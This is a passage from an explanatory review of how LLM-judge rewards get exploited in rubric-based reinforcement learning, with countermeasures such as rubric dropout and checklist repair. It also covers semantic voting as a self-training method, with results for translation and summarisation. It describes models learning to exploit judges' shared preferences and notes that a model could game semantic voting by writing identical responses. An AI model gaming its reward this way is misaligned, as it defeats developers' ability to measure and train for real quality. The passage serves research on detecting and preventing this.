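Open-ended tasks have no hidden answer key, so researchers use stronger judges instead. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model's responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. One warning sign is the share of checklist items that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to agree that an item is met. Each of these models has an F1 of about 0.80 against human graders, so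 their agreement is good evidence that an item is met, but not proof. Zhou's panel of small models shows that unanimous judges can all be wrong once the model in training has learned to exploit their shared preferences.

Other methods are meant to make the reward harder to exploit. Rubric Dropout removes some checklist items at random at every step, so the model never trains against a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty checklists before training starts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which known weaknesses of a judge a model will exploit, so developers can reject a bad judge in advance.

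### Voting by similarity instead of judging

*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids self-judging. When answers are short, a model can improve by treating its most common answer as correct. The method extends this idea to texts that never match word for word.

1. The model writes 64 responses to one input.
2. An embedding model turns each response into a vector.
3. A program groups similar responses, keeps the largest group and discards the rest as outliers.
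4. Each remaining response gets a score equal to its average cosine similarity to the others in the group.
5. The responses with the highest and lowest scores form a pair for DPO.

The table compares this with self-judging on a 5-point scale. The figures for translation into English are BLEU scores, which count phrases shared with a human translation. The figures for news summaries are ROUGE-L scores, a similar measure of overlap.

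| Model and task | Before training | Self-judging | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, German | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.2 |
| Qwen-7B, news summaries | 16.4 | 7.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama-8B, French | 24.3 | 11.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama-8B, news summaries | 20.7 | 0.1 | 20.7 |

Semantic voting is the safer method. Self-judging sometimes matched it, as on Spanish with Qwen-7B, but in other cases it ruined the model. Semantic voting rarely did harm, although it barely improved Llama-8B. When Jiang and colleagues swapped the winners and losers in the pairs, training made nearly all the models worse, so the votes contain information about quality. Building the pairs took 0.1% to 5% of the time that self-evaluation methods needed.

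The approach assumes that the most typical response is the best one. This is reasonable for translation, where a mistake in one response is usually missing from the others, but doubtful for a poem or unusual advice. The assumption fails whenever the model makes the same mistake in most of its responses. Jiang and colleagues tested only translation and summarisation. A model could also exploit the votes by writing the same response 64 times, which would get a perfect score of 1, so many rounds of training could reward uniformity instead of quality.
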